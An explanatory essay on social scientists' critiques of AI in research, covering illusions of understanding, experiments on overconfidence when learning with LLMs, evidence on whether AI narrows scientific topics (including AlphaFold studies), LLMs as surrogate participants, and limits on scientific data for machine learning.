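# Social scientists' critiques of AI in science and the illusion of understanding

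## How AI is said to make researchers overrate their understanding

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage of scientific work, from reading the literature to analysing data and reviewing papers. Anthropologists, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have criticised this, worrying that scientists could publish more results, including more correct ones, while understanding less of why those results hold. Much of their criticism has little to do with invented facts or biased training data. The danger for an individual researcher is an *illusion of understanding*, the belief that one understands something better than one does.

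*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) sets out the argument at length. Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett is a psychologist at Princeton. Their article is a Perspective in Nature and contains no new experiment. They read recent publications in which scientists describe what AI could do for research, sorted these hopes into four "visions", and drew on older work in psychology and philosophy to say what might go wrong. In a Scientific American interview with both of them, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri traced the project to claims that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind ChatGPT and Claude, could replace human subjects in research.

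| Vision | Stage of research | Human limit it promises to overcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Too much literature, of uneven quality, for biased readers to digest | A tool that summarises a field's papers and proposes hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Data collection | Data that cost too much time or money to gather | An LLM that answers a survey in place of people |
| Quant | Data analysis | Datasets too large or complex for people to curate and analyse | A model that labels the functions of proteins |
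| Arbiter | Peer review | Too many papers and proposals, and biased reviewers | A model that predicts from a paper's wording whether its findings will replicate |

The Surrogate is perhaps the strangest of the four visions. Scientific American describes how computer scientists used ChatGPT to simulate the Milgram experiment, a 1960s study of obedience in which people believed they were giving someone painful electric shocks on an authority's orders. Of the simulated participants, 75% gave shocks of 300 volts or more, a result similar to the human one. The visions also increase the need for one another. Surrogates produce large datasets that need Quants to analyze them, and the resulting papers need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to read them.

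Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all uses of AI in research. Crockett has used machine learning for years and is excited about its potential. They write that the risk may be low when researchers use AI for routine tasks, such as composing emails, or for tasks within their own expertise, such as writing code they could have written themselves given enough time. They add that even competent use can help one kind of research crowd out others.

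### From trust to a feeling of understanding

The argument starts from the fact that no scientist can know a whole field. Scientists therefore divide the work, and each has to keep track of who knows what and whom to believe. Messeri and Crockett call such a group a community of knowledge. They use *epistemic trust* to mean trusting a source to provide accurate, reliable information, and people increasingly place this trust in digital tools as well as in colleagues.

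AI is well placed to win that trust. In the experiments they review, people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective, called for deliberation or were harder, when human bias would do harm, and when workloads were heavy. Research fits these conditions, and scientists also encourage trust by describing AI "partners" that will not cherry-pick the literature or play favourites in peer review. People also defer to whoever seems to understand a subject more deeply, and the term "deep learning" encourages them to think AI has that deeper understanding.

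People prefer explanations that are simple, broad, numerical and reductive, meaning that they account for a thing by its smaller parts. AI tools often give answers of this kind, such as a short summary of an entire literature or a single score for a paper's quality. Such answers produce a feeling of understanding, but not always actual understanding. Jolly and Chang had similarly argued in *The Flatland Fallacy* that simple explanations lead psychologists like themselves to believe they have understood complex phenomena.

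In the last step, a person with access to an answer that someone or something else holds mistakenly counts it among the things she knows. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski explains why this matters in practice. He treats understanding as the ability to draw correct inferences about something, above all about what would happen if things were different. The *sense* of understanding is only a feeling, but people use it partly to decide when to stop looking, so a scientist with a false sense of understanding stops too early.

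Messeri and Crockett distinguish three illusions. The *illusion of explanatory depth* is overrating how well one can explain how something works. The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that the hypotheses AI tools can test are all the testable hypotheses. The *illusion of objectivity* is believing that an AI tool has no standpoint (a perspective that comes from a person's social position, training or experience) or that it represents every standpoint. The illusions of breadth and objectivity concern whole fields and what happens when one method or one kind of researcher dominates them. The experiments on individuals bear almost entirely on explanatory depth.

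### When a model predicts well for the wrong reason

One way AI can create an illusion of depth is through the *prediction–explanation fallacy*, the uncritical use of a predictive model as an explanation. Messeri and Crockett illustrate the illusion with a drawing of a scientist who asks a Quant to predict phenomenon X, reads "Accuracy = 97%" on the screen, and believes she understands X better than she does.

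*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives a historical example that shows how a high accuracy figure could mislead a researcher. In 1886 Simon Newcomb noted that quinine consumption and fever rose together because people in feverish regions took quinine, and that nobody should conclude that quinine causes fever. Suppose a team trains a model on data that include quinine sales from 1,000 districts, half of them with an outbreak of fever. The model learns to label a district feverish if quinine sells well there. It labels 485 of the 500 feverish districts and 485 of the 500 healthy ones correctly, which is 97% accuracy. But the sales are an effect of the fever. If a charity buys quinine in 200 of the healthy districts to give away there, the model labels all 200 feverish and its accuracy falls to about 78%, though nobody's health has changed. A minister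 who took the model for an explanation might ban quinine, which would remove the treatment without reducing the fever.

By Ylikoski's test, the team could predict the cases it had seen but not what would happen if something changed. This also happens without machines. Shiffrin and colleagues recount that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but gave a reason that would have failed on slight variants of the problem. Messeri and Crockett grant that the tension between prediction and explanation long predates AI. A complex model adds opacity, because hardly anyone can see quinine sales among millions of parameters, though anyone can see them in a short equation.

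As evidence that scientists do overrate their understanding, Messeri and Crockett point to considerable overoptimism in scientific claims based on the performance of machine-learning models. This is good evidence of misplaced confidence in performance figures, but it does not settle whether the scientists also believed they knew the cause.

### The experiments behind the argument

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the founding experiment in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes its design. The experimenters taught participants a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation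 and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after participants tried to explain the items. According to Ylikoski, the drop was strong across several studies, and participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. People judged their knowledge much more accurately when it concerned facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Keil gave several reasons why people overrate their understanding. One is that they rarely give explanations, so they have little record of past failures to learn from. An AI assistant that writes explanations for them would leave them even fewer occasions to explain things themselves.

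*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. If so, some of the fall in ratings would instead reflect a change in how people interpreted the question. The training on the scale should have limited this, though probably not removed it.

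Two later experiments, which Messeri and Crockett summarise, support the idea that people mistake access to knowledge for having it themselves. When Sloman and Rabb (2016) told online participants that scientists understood a phenomenon well, the participants reported understanding it better themselves, with no basis for this. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they themselves knew. In work from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, students overestimated their own knowledge after answering test questions with AI assistance.

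There is much less evidence that working scientists overestimate the depth of their understanding. Messeri and Crockett write that they do, citing a chapter in which Ylikoski proposed the idea as an empirical hypothesis. His reasons are sensible, but they are arguments rather than measurements. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and journals give them many guidelines for presenting methods and data but none for explanations. Researchers at the frontier have no expert answer to check their own against, and they have to judge specialists whose work they are not competent to assess.

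Shiffrin and colleagues go further and argue that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do, even without AI. They draw on history and on the example of linear regression, which most scientists use and, in their experience, understand less well than they think. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), Daniel Heck objects to the word "illusion", arguing that every explanation is incomplete and that incompleteness alone is not an illusion. He would keep the term for cases such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or do not realise how narrow their explanation is. The objection is a good one, and it means that experiments on AI must show that users think they know more than they do, not only that they know little.

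### What happens to people who use LLMs

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 participants in total. In the basic set-up, which Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, either from an LLM or by following links from a Google search. They took as long as they liked, then wrote advice to a friend. The LLM users wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found the LLM-based advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than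 Web Search* (2025).

Melumad and Yun also tested whether the gap arose because the chatbot supplied less varied material. The gap remained when both groups saw the same facts, and again when everyone used Google but only some learned from its AI summaries. It seems to depend on whether people synthesize the material themselves.

Yet the LLM users, who had shallower knowledge than the other group, also felt that they had learned less. This does not fit a simple illusion of understanding, but it does not rule one out, because both groups may have overrated themselves and a comparison between them would not show it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and people with a stake in the topic might behave differently.

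Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured overestimation directly in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They recruited people in the US online to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test using GPT-4o, which participants had to prompt at least once per problem. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had got right. The first study had 246 participants and no control group, so the researchers compared them with 3,543 people from an earlier study without AI. The second study had 452 participants, a control group, and a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

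| Group | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

The researchers' university, Aalto, announced the work under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, which shows that people without AI overestimated themselves just as much. The statistical analysis in the first study did show about twice as much bias with AI as without, but the comparison was with the older sample. The comparison with the control group in the second study showed no clear difference.

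Participants in the first study thought that GPT-4o on its own would have solved 17.7 problems, when it averaged 13.65. That looks like misplaced trust in the tool, as Messeri and Crockett would expect. Participants also estimated, before and after the task, how many problems they could solve without AI. If they had mistaken the machine's ability for their own, the second estimate should have been higher, but it barely changed, from 11.64 to 11.61. They overrated the machine, and with it their joint score, but forty minutes of working with AI did not raise their opinion of their own ability.

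Participants also did little to check the AI's answers. In the first study, 59% relied heavily on the AI, pasting in the questions and accepting the answers without scrutiny. Aalto University notes that most users rarely prompted more than once per question. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers one explanation, that instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally make people monitor themselves, especially novices.

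*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides more recent evidence against the illusion. In its experiment, 704 participants in five groups predicted their scores on a final test, and on average every group predicted too low. Participants without AI underestimated themselves by 0.93 points and those with AI alone by 0.53, on a scale from −6 to 6. This difference is in the direction critics would expect, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

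Studies of students are also mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes one in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but then did worse than a control group using traditional study methods. This is close to what Messeri and Crockett fear. But *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which LLM use tends to be associated with better achievement and, more moderately, with better higher-order reasoning.

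None of these experiments tested working scientists on their own research. Fernandes and colleagues had only 14 participants with doctorates in their first study and 21 in their second, and these participants answered law-school questions.

### Reliance on colleagues, and the protection of expertise

This kind of dependence is not new in science. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a scientist must accept many claims on trust from colleagues whose evidence she could not assess herself. Scientists also rely on instruments they could not build. If relying on colleagues and instruments in this way is acceptable, it is not obvious why relying on an AI model should be different.

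Keil, whose experiments the critics rely on heavily, strengthens this objection in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010). He writes that scientists' own understanding may not be so different from the coarse and patchy understanding of laypeople, and that science still works because scientists learn to use understanding beyond their own. On this view, an illusion of depth is normal in individuals and doesn't stop science from working.

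Much of this seems right, and Messeri and Crockett concede that the illusion of depth is not unique to AI. But the objection leaves out the case in which nobody understands. A chemist who relies on a statistician can put what-if questions to someone in the community who can answer them, but there may be no such person when a team relies on an opaque model with 97% accuracy. Testing whether AI inflates confidence more than colleagues do would require comparing scientists who get an analysis from a model with scientists who get the same analysis from a human specialist. The experiments so far compare AI with web search or with no help.

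Expertise might also protect scientists. Messeri and Crockett list this as an open question, though they assume it helps somewhat in their example of low-risk coding. A researcher who could have done the work herself is better able to notice a result that is too good to be true. But *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in both experts and novices. Knowing about AI does not seem to help either. In both studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly judged their own scores slightly *less* accurately (correlations of about 0.2). Those ratings were self-reports, however, and they covered knowledge of AI rather than of a scientific field such as biology.

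The larger problem is that AI encourages researchers to work outside their expertise. A team without a statistician can now run an analysis it could not have run before. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to check it. Expertise that protects scientists in their own field may not help them much in another.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

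Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models, or models that no longer invent facts, would not prevent these illusions. They write that the risks may even grow as the tools become more convincingly human-like.

This is probably wrong for overconfidence about *results*, which shrinks as the model improves. Participants in the law-school experiments guessed that they had solved about 17 of 20 problems, and they were wrong largely because the May 2024 version of GPT-4o solved fewer than 14. If the same people copied their answers from a model that solved 19, a guess of 17 would be too low.

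Overconfidence about *reasons* need not shrink. A person who copies 19 correct answers learns no more logic than one who copies 14, and she has less cause to look closely because she meets fewer mistakes. Melumad and Yun's finding supports this half of the claim, since learning stayed shallower even when the facts were the same. They also tested a version of GPT that supplied live web links beside its summaries, but people who had read a summary had little motivation to open the links, and their knowledge remained shallower than that of the Google users. Better design may still help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback that prompted people to reflect on their own thinking reduced how much they handed over to the assistant, though it did not make their predictions of their own scores significantly more accurate.

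The claim that better models make the illusion worse is so far a prediction. Fernandes and colleagues used a single model, and the comparisons Melumad describes vary the form of the answers, not the model's ability. A stronger model can also explain its results better and answer follow-up questions, which might deepen a scientist's understanding if she asks them. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would suit a direct test. Working scientists would rate how well they understand a result they obtained with AI, then explain it and answer what-if questions without help. They would do this with both a weaker and a stronger model.

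## Whether AI narrows the questions that science asks

If most scientists in a field pick questions that AI handles easily, other questions go unstudied, even if each scientist understands her own results well. Messeri and Crockett compare this to monoculture in farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but one pest can ruin all of it. They use *monoculture of knowing* for the dominance of one way of asking and answering research questions, and *monoculture of knowers* for the dominance of one standpoint among the people who produce knowledge.

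A monoculture of knowing can develop without anyone intending it. AI makes some kinds of study faster and cheaper, so scientists who do those studies publish more and are cited more. Other teams copy them, often using a tool they could not have built. The tool's builders made dozens or even hundreds of choices about training data and what to measure. Later users rarely see those choices and may assume the tool is the only way to study the subject. Questions that depend on local detail, or that nobody can turn into numbers, get less attention. But new findings keep appearing, so the field seems to be covering everything, which is called the illusion of exploratory breadth.

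A similar narrowing occurred as online studies became popular in social science. Questionnaires in which people describe their own behaviour became more common than direct measures of behaviour, which are harder to run on a website. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that any new technique can have this effect when scientists rush to adopt it, but they think AI is riskier because it applies to so many sciences and because scientists imagine it as a superhuman colleague.

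### Evidence from 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not. The rewards that Messeri and Crockett's argument depends on are therefore large, whether or not AI use causes them.

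To measure how much ground the papers cover, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found their average position *c*, and measured the distance from *c* to the farthest paper in the sample:

*knowledge extent* = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

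They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and found that the median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. This measure is rather fragile because it depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics.

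The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%" is stronger than the measurement supports, because the measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding a small, slightly narrower group of papers to a much larger one does not make the whole narrower unless scientists drop other topics to use AI. Some probably do, but the 4.63% figure does not measure how many.

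Selection may also explain part of the gap. A geologist with a dozen rock samples cannot train a neural network the way a seismologist with decades of recordings can. AI papers would therefore cluster in data-rich areas even if no scientist had changed topic because of AI. Hao and colleagues found that data availability seems to be a major influence on where scientists use AI, and that a topic's earlier impact and funding priority are almost unrelated to where they use it. The productivity advantage held when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

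Hao and colleagues also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite one another. They found 22% less of this *follow-on engagement* around AI papers. For example, if ten papers cite an original, there are 45 possible links among them, and a 22% drop would reduce nine actual links to seven. UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic but interact less and duplicate more of each other's work. However, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover on average 3.46% *more* ground than those that cite a non-AI paper, so the narrowing does not come from individual AI papers leading to a narrower range of later work.

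Most of this evidence is about older technology. Hao and colleagues date the era of generative AI from 2023, and the most common methods in their data include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that long predate ChatGPT. They report that the early data on generative AI follow the same pattern. But LLMs can work with a field's text as well as its numerical data, and using them may not draw researchers to data-rich topics as strongly as using neural networks that have to be trained from scratch.

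### AlphaFold and less-studied proteins

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found nearly the opposite in one field. They studied AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic code. Solving one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

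This created a natural experiment. Biologists already had experimental structures for about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in the curated database that Hill and Stein used. AlphaFold gave them little new information about those proteins but a great deal about the rest. Basic research on proteins without an experimental structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, the opposite of what would be expected if AI drew attention to subjects already rich in data. The new papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which is evidence that AlphaFold caused the change. Hill and Stein call this a "floodlight" effect. They found no similar rise in early drug research over three years, though those results are noisy.

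Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, using 245,396 experimental structures. Before AlphaFold2, the share of projects on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the old trend had continued.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference between tools with a simple model. A researcher chooses the project with the best expected payoff, and an AI tool raises the chance of success more for some projects than for others. Suppose a familiar protein offers an 80% chance of a result worth 1, and a novel protein offers a 20% chance of a result worth 3. Ignoring costs, the expected payoffs are 0.8 and 0.6, so she picks the familiar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 88% and 40% changes the payoffs to 0.88 and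 1.2, so she switches to the novel one. They call such a tool *frontier-expanding*. A tool that instead raised the chances to 95% and 21% would give her even more reason to stay with the familiar protein, and they call that kind *data-reinforcing*.

The two sets of findings can largely be reconciled. Many of the tools in Hao and colleagues' data need a large dataset to be useful, so they help most where data already exist. AlphaFold also learned from existing data, but it gave other biologists information about proteins they knew little about. The studies also count different things. A biologist who looks up a predicted structure may never mention AI in her title or abstract, and Hao and colleagues say that their method misses such uses. Some of AlphaFold's widening effect may therefore be counted among their "non-AI" papers.

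The AlphaFold findings do not remove the worry about a monoculture of knowing, however, because scientists can study more proteins without studying them in more ways. In Sun and colleagues' data, the recovery also appeared mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold gave confident predictions. There was little benefit for proteins that it predicts poorly, which is a smaller-scale example of the neglect Messeri and Crockett warn about.

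### When uniform advice does harm

If AI does make researchers more alike, that could still be good for science, because a field gains when everyone abandons a bad method. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when this similarity is harmful.

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated communities of 100 research teams. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt a certain method. The value of each decision depends on five of the others in some runs and nine in the rest, so a change that helps one team can hurt another. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, the "computational" ones. In each round, a team copies a more successful neighbour, tries a change within its own expertise, or asks the AI, and it keeps the result only if its overall score improves. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often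 teams asked the AI and how separable the problem was, meaning how far a team could settle the computational decisions without regard to the other ten. They tested three kinds of AI advice and compared each community with an identical one without AI, over 1,000 runs per setting.

| Advice | What the AI recommends | Effect on final results | Effect on variety among teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational decisions of the best team | Helps with highly separable problems and low to moderate use; elsewhere often useless or harmful | Falls in every setting, by 25% on average |
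| Randomised | Those of a team drawn from the top tenth | Helps only with separable problems, but withstands heavier use | Falls in every setting |
| Personalised | The one computational change that would most improve this team's own strategy | Helps across most settings, to varying degrees | Holds steady or rises slightly at low use |

Uniform advice gave communities an early gain. Where teams had broad expertise of their own, the gain often turned into a loss by the end, because everyone settled on a decent strategy before anyone found a better one. Researchers who judged an AI tool by its first few years could easily miss the later loss.

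The loss of variety under uniform advice is unsurprising, since the designers built a tool that tells everyone to copy the same team. The finding that this loss helps on some problems and hurts on others is more useful. Real LLMs probably fall between the uniform and personalised versions, because they respond to what a user tells them about her project but draw on the same training. The simulated personalised tool predicts exactly how well each change will work, which no real tool does. The simulated teams also recognise bad advice at once and lose only a round by asking for it, whereas real scientists may follow bad advice for years.

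### Who produces the knowledge

Messeri and Crockett base their argument about a monoculture of knowers on the history of science. For a long time, scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for neutrality, which philosophers call *weak objectivity*. *Strong objectivity* means taking researchers' standpoints into account and treating the differences between them as a source of new ideas and a check on error, much as journals ask several people to review a paper. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists who regard AI as neutral will return to weak objectivity, because the tools reflect the standpoints of their builders and of the dominant groups in their training data.

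They cite a fair amount of evidence that teams whose members think differently solve problems better, particularly complex ones, and produce higher-quality patents. Papers by teams with more ethnic and gender diversity also receive more citations. Scientists' choice of topic correlates with their race and gender, so when a field loses some of its scientists, the questions they would have studied may go unasked.

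The citation evidence complicates the critics' case because papers that use AI also get more citations. Anyone who takes citations as a sign that diverse teams do better science needs a reason not to apply the same standard to AI. The evidence on topics suits the critics' argument better because it concerns which questions scientists ask. Messeri and Crockett also report that scholars from minority groups tend to make more innovative contributions but that other scientists take these up less, which suggests that citations undervalue some of the work that diversity brings.

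It is unclear whether AI is making scientists less diverse. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams, which could mean fewer ways into a research career. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found that AlphaFold raised lower-ranked universities' share of papers in top journals. But Hill and Stein cite work by Yu (2026), which found that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that the gap between more-cited and less-cited researchers widened.

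### LLMs in place of human participants

Using LLMs as stand-ins for people combines both monocultures. Researchers often justify it with an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". They check that an LLM gives human-like answers in a known experiment, such as a game in which players decide whether to trust each other with money, and then use it to study human trust more broadly. LLMs are also tempting because they are cheaper. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) mentions a study that put the cost of exploratory research at $2,125 with LLMs and $375,000 with people.

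In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), Crockett and Messeri object to the inference that an LLM that matches participants in experiments will also match people elsewhere. Messeri explained their reasoning on a March 2026 panel, recorded in Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026). Over several decades, experimental psychologists made their participants easier to control. They held people's heads still with chin rests, then had them point and click at a computer, then recruited them online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. By the time LLMs arrived, a "participant" was often someone answering prompts on a screen. An LLM can match that person partly because psychologists had already removed most of what an LLM cannot do. A match on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about how people behave elsewhere.

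The Nautilus article gives a good example of what science could lose this way. As a graduate student, its author tracked people's eye movements while they followed spoken instructions to handle real objects. Almost nobody knew then how language directs the eyes, so an LLM would have had no relevant data to extrapolate from.

Even on standard tasks, LLMs match human participants only partly. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* cites studies in which LLMs' answers varied too little and exaggerated the size of effects. Newer models are not necessarily better stand-ins for people. Nautilus reports that since 2022, models that predict text more accurately have matched human reading times less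 well, because they do not share people's limited working memory.

A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts the critique of surrogates but argues that it overlooks another use of LLMs. Psychologists rely too heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, partly because cross-cultural studies are expensive and some communities are hard to recruit. By helping with such studies, LLMs could let psychologists study a wider range of people, who would still supply the answers themselves. A lab might use an LLM to adapt a questionnaire for twenty languages and have native speakers check each version.

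The reply is right about this, and little in it contradicts Crockett and Messeri. Some labs will use the money they save to study more kinds of people. But a lab short of funds can also run studies without human participants, and journals that accept simulated participants would make that the easier choice.

### More papers

The claim that scientists will produce more has held up well. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of LLM use in preprint abstracts. Scientists who adopted LLMs posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. Many of the largest increases were among researchers who were probably not native English speakers. Adopters also cited more books, as well as newer and less-cited papers, which is evidence against the idea that LLMs direct everyone to the same literature.

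On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the cap as a stopgap response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a then-record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

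Messeri said on the March panel that there was already ample evidence for some of the changes she and Crockett had imagined. That is fair for the volume of papers, but paper counts don't measure understanding. A scientist who understands a subject well may still publish a thin paper to lengthen a list of publications. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to widening a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If the delay in science comes from reviewing and moderating papers, extra papers will mostly add to the backlog.

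### Crockett's proposals

In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) argues that industry funding also narrows research questions. As public money becomes scarce, social scientists turn to technology companies, which gives them a reason to ask questions that suit the companies' tools and to avoid questions the companies would not welcome. Crockett wants researchers to build tools for specific tasks instead of relying on general-purpose systems, and to use open-source models with clear documentation. Crockett also calls for continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic research, and for scientists to be more open about conflicts of interest from industry funding.

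Open models would make it easier to check and repeat a study, since companies can change their own models without notice. Task-specific tools look less promising as a cure for monoculture, because most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data was task-specific and its use still clustered around data-rich topics. Funding qualitative work addresses the problem more directly, because it supports questions that the tools handle badly. For the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues similarly want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data from places they could not reach before, as well as AI that analyses existing data.

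## Listgarten's argument that science lacks the data AI needs

Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning for biology, doubts that AI can make many major discoveries with the data scientists now have. She gave her reasons in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT* (2024), a short commentary in Nature Biotechnology. She is concerned with how often AI can work well, while Messeri and Crockett worry about what happens to scientists' understanding when it does.

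Listgarten writes that AI will keep advancing science "at a rate not achievable without it", and that ChatGPT and similar models will be incredibly useful for digesting the literature. But she does not expect them to be "virtual scientists" anytime soon, or machine learning alone to bring sudden leaps on the major open questions. By science she means biology, chemistry and physics. The 2023 preprint of her commentary explicitly excludes applied fields such as medicine.

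### How little data there is

Her starting point is that machine learning draws its power from very large amounts of data. Chatbots and image generators had the internet to learn from, and science has nothing comparable. These are some of her figures, from 2022 and 2023:

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Images paired with text (LAION) | Nearly 6 billion pairs |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | About 3 billion, with billions more each month |
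| Protein sequences (UniRef) | About 250 million |
| Chemical structures (ChemSpider) | 128 million |
| Organic reactions (Open Reaction Database) | 2.5 million |
| Protein structures used to train AlphaFold2 | About 170,000 |
| RNA structures | 1,663 |

People add to the web as they go about their day, whereas scientific data usually require trained staff and expensive equipment. Listgarten cites an estimate that replacing the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold2, would cost about $20 billion, or $100,000 per structure. If RNA structures cost the same, a dataset with as many of them as there were protein structures in AlphaFold2's training data would cost about $17 billion.

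She also notes that academics and companies often keep their data to themselves. Sharing it could therefore reduce the shortage without new experiments.

Science has less data than the web, but the counts don't measure how much data a given problem needs. A caption may be a few words long, while one protein structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms. DeepMind succeeded with 170,000 structures, a tiny dataset by web standards.

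### Why AlphaFold2 succeeded

AlphaFold2 might suggest that AI's potential in science is limitless. Listgarten thinks it was a rare case in which three conditions held together:

1. Researchers could easily state the problem in numbers. Given a protein's sequence, the model has to predict its shape.
2. Biologists had already spent decades collecting enough examples to train a complex model.
3. Researchers could measure success by testing the model on proteins whose structures they knew but had kept out of its training data.

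RNA structure prediction falls short only on data. Researchers can state the problem and check predictions much as they do for proteins, but they had only 1,663 examples. Listgarten says that even for proteins, answering important questions about how structures move and how they depend on their surroundings will take more data. She adds that scientists may not yet have formulated the most interesting questions.

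The three conditions are a good guide to where AI will do well, but are probably met more often than she suggests. She calls protein structure arguably the only problem in biology, or possibly in all the sciences, that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, counted more than 2,600 specialised AI models, including some for materials discovery and weather forecasting. Weather forecasting seems to meet all three, since forecasters have decades of measurements and can check each prediction within days.

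### The perpetual motion machine

If real data are scarce, researchers might use AI to produce *synthetic data*, which come from a model or simulation instead of observation. Listgarten compares the simplest version of this to a perpetual motion machine, because a model that learns only from its own output cannot gain information.

A coin makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a researcher flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. Her best estimate of the chance of heads is 60%, with a standard error of

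√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about five percentage points. The coin could quite possibly be fair. She now builds a model that gives heads 60% of the time, generates a million more flips and adds them to her data. The estimate is still about 60%, but the same formula now gives a standard error of about 0.0005. A fair coin now appears to be some 200 standard errors away from her result, so she concludes with great confidence that the coin is biased. If it is in fact fair, she is still wrong by ten percentage points, exactly as she was after the first 100 flips. A million *real* flips would have corrected her.

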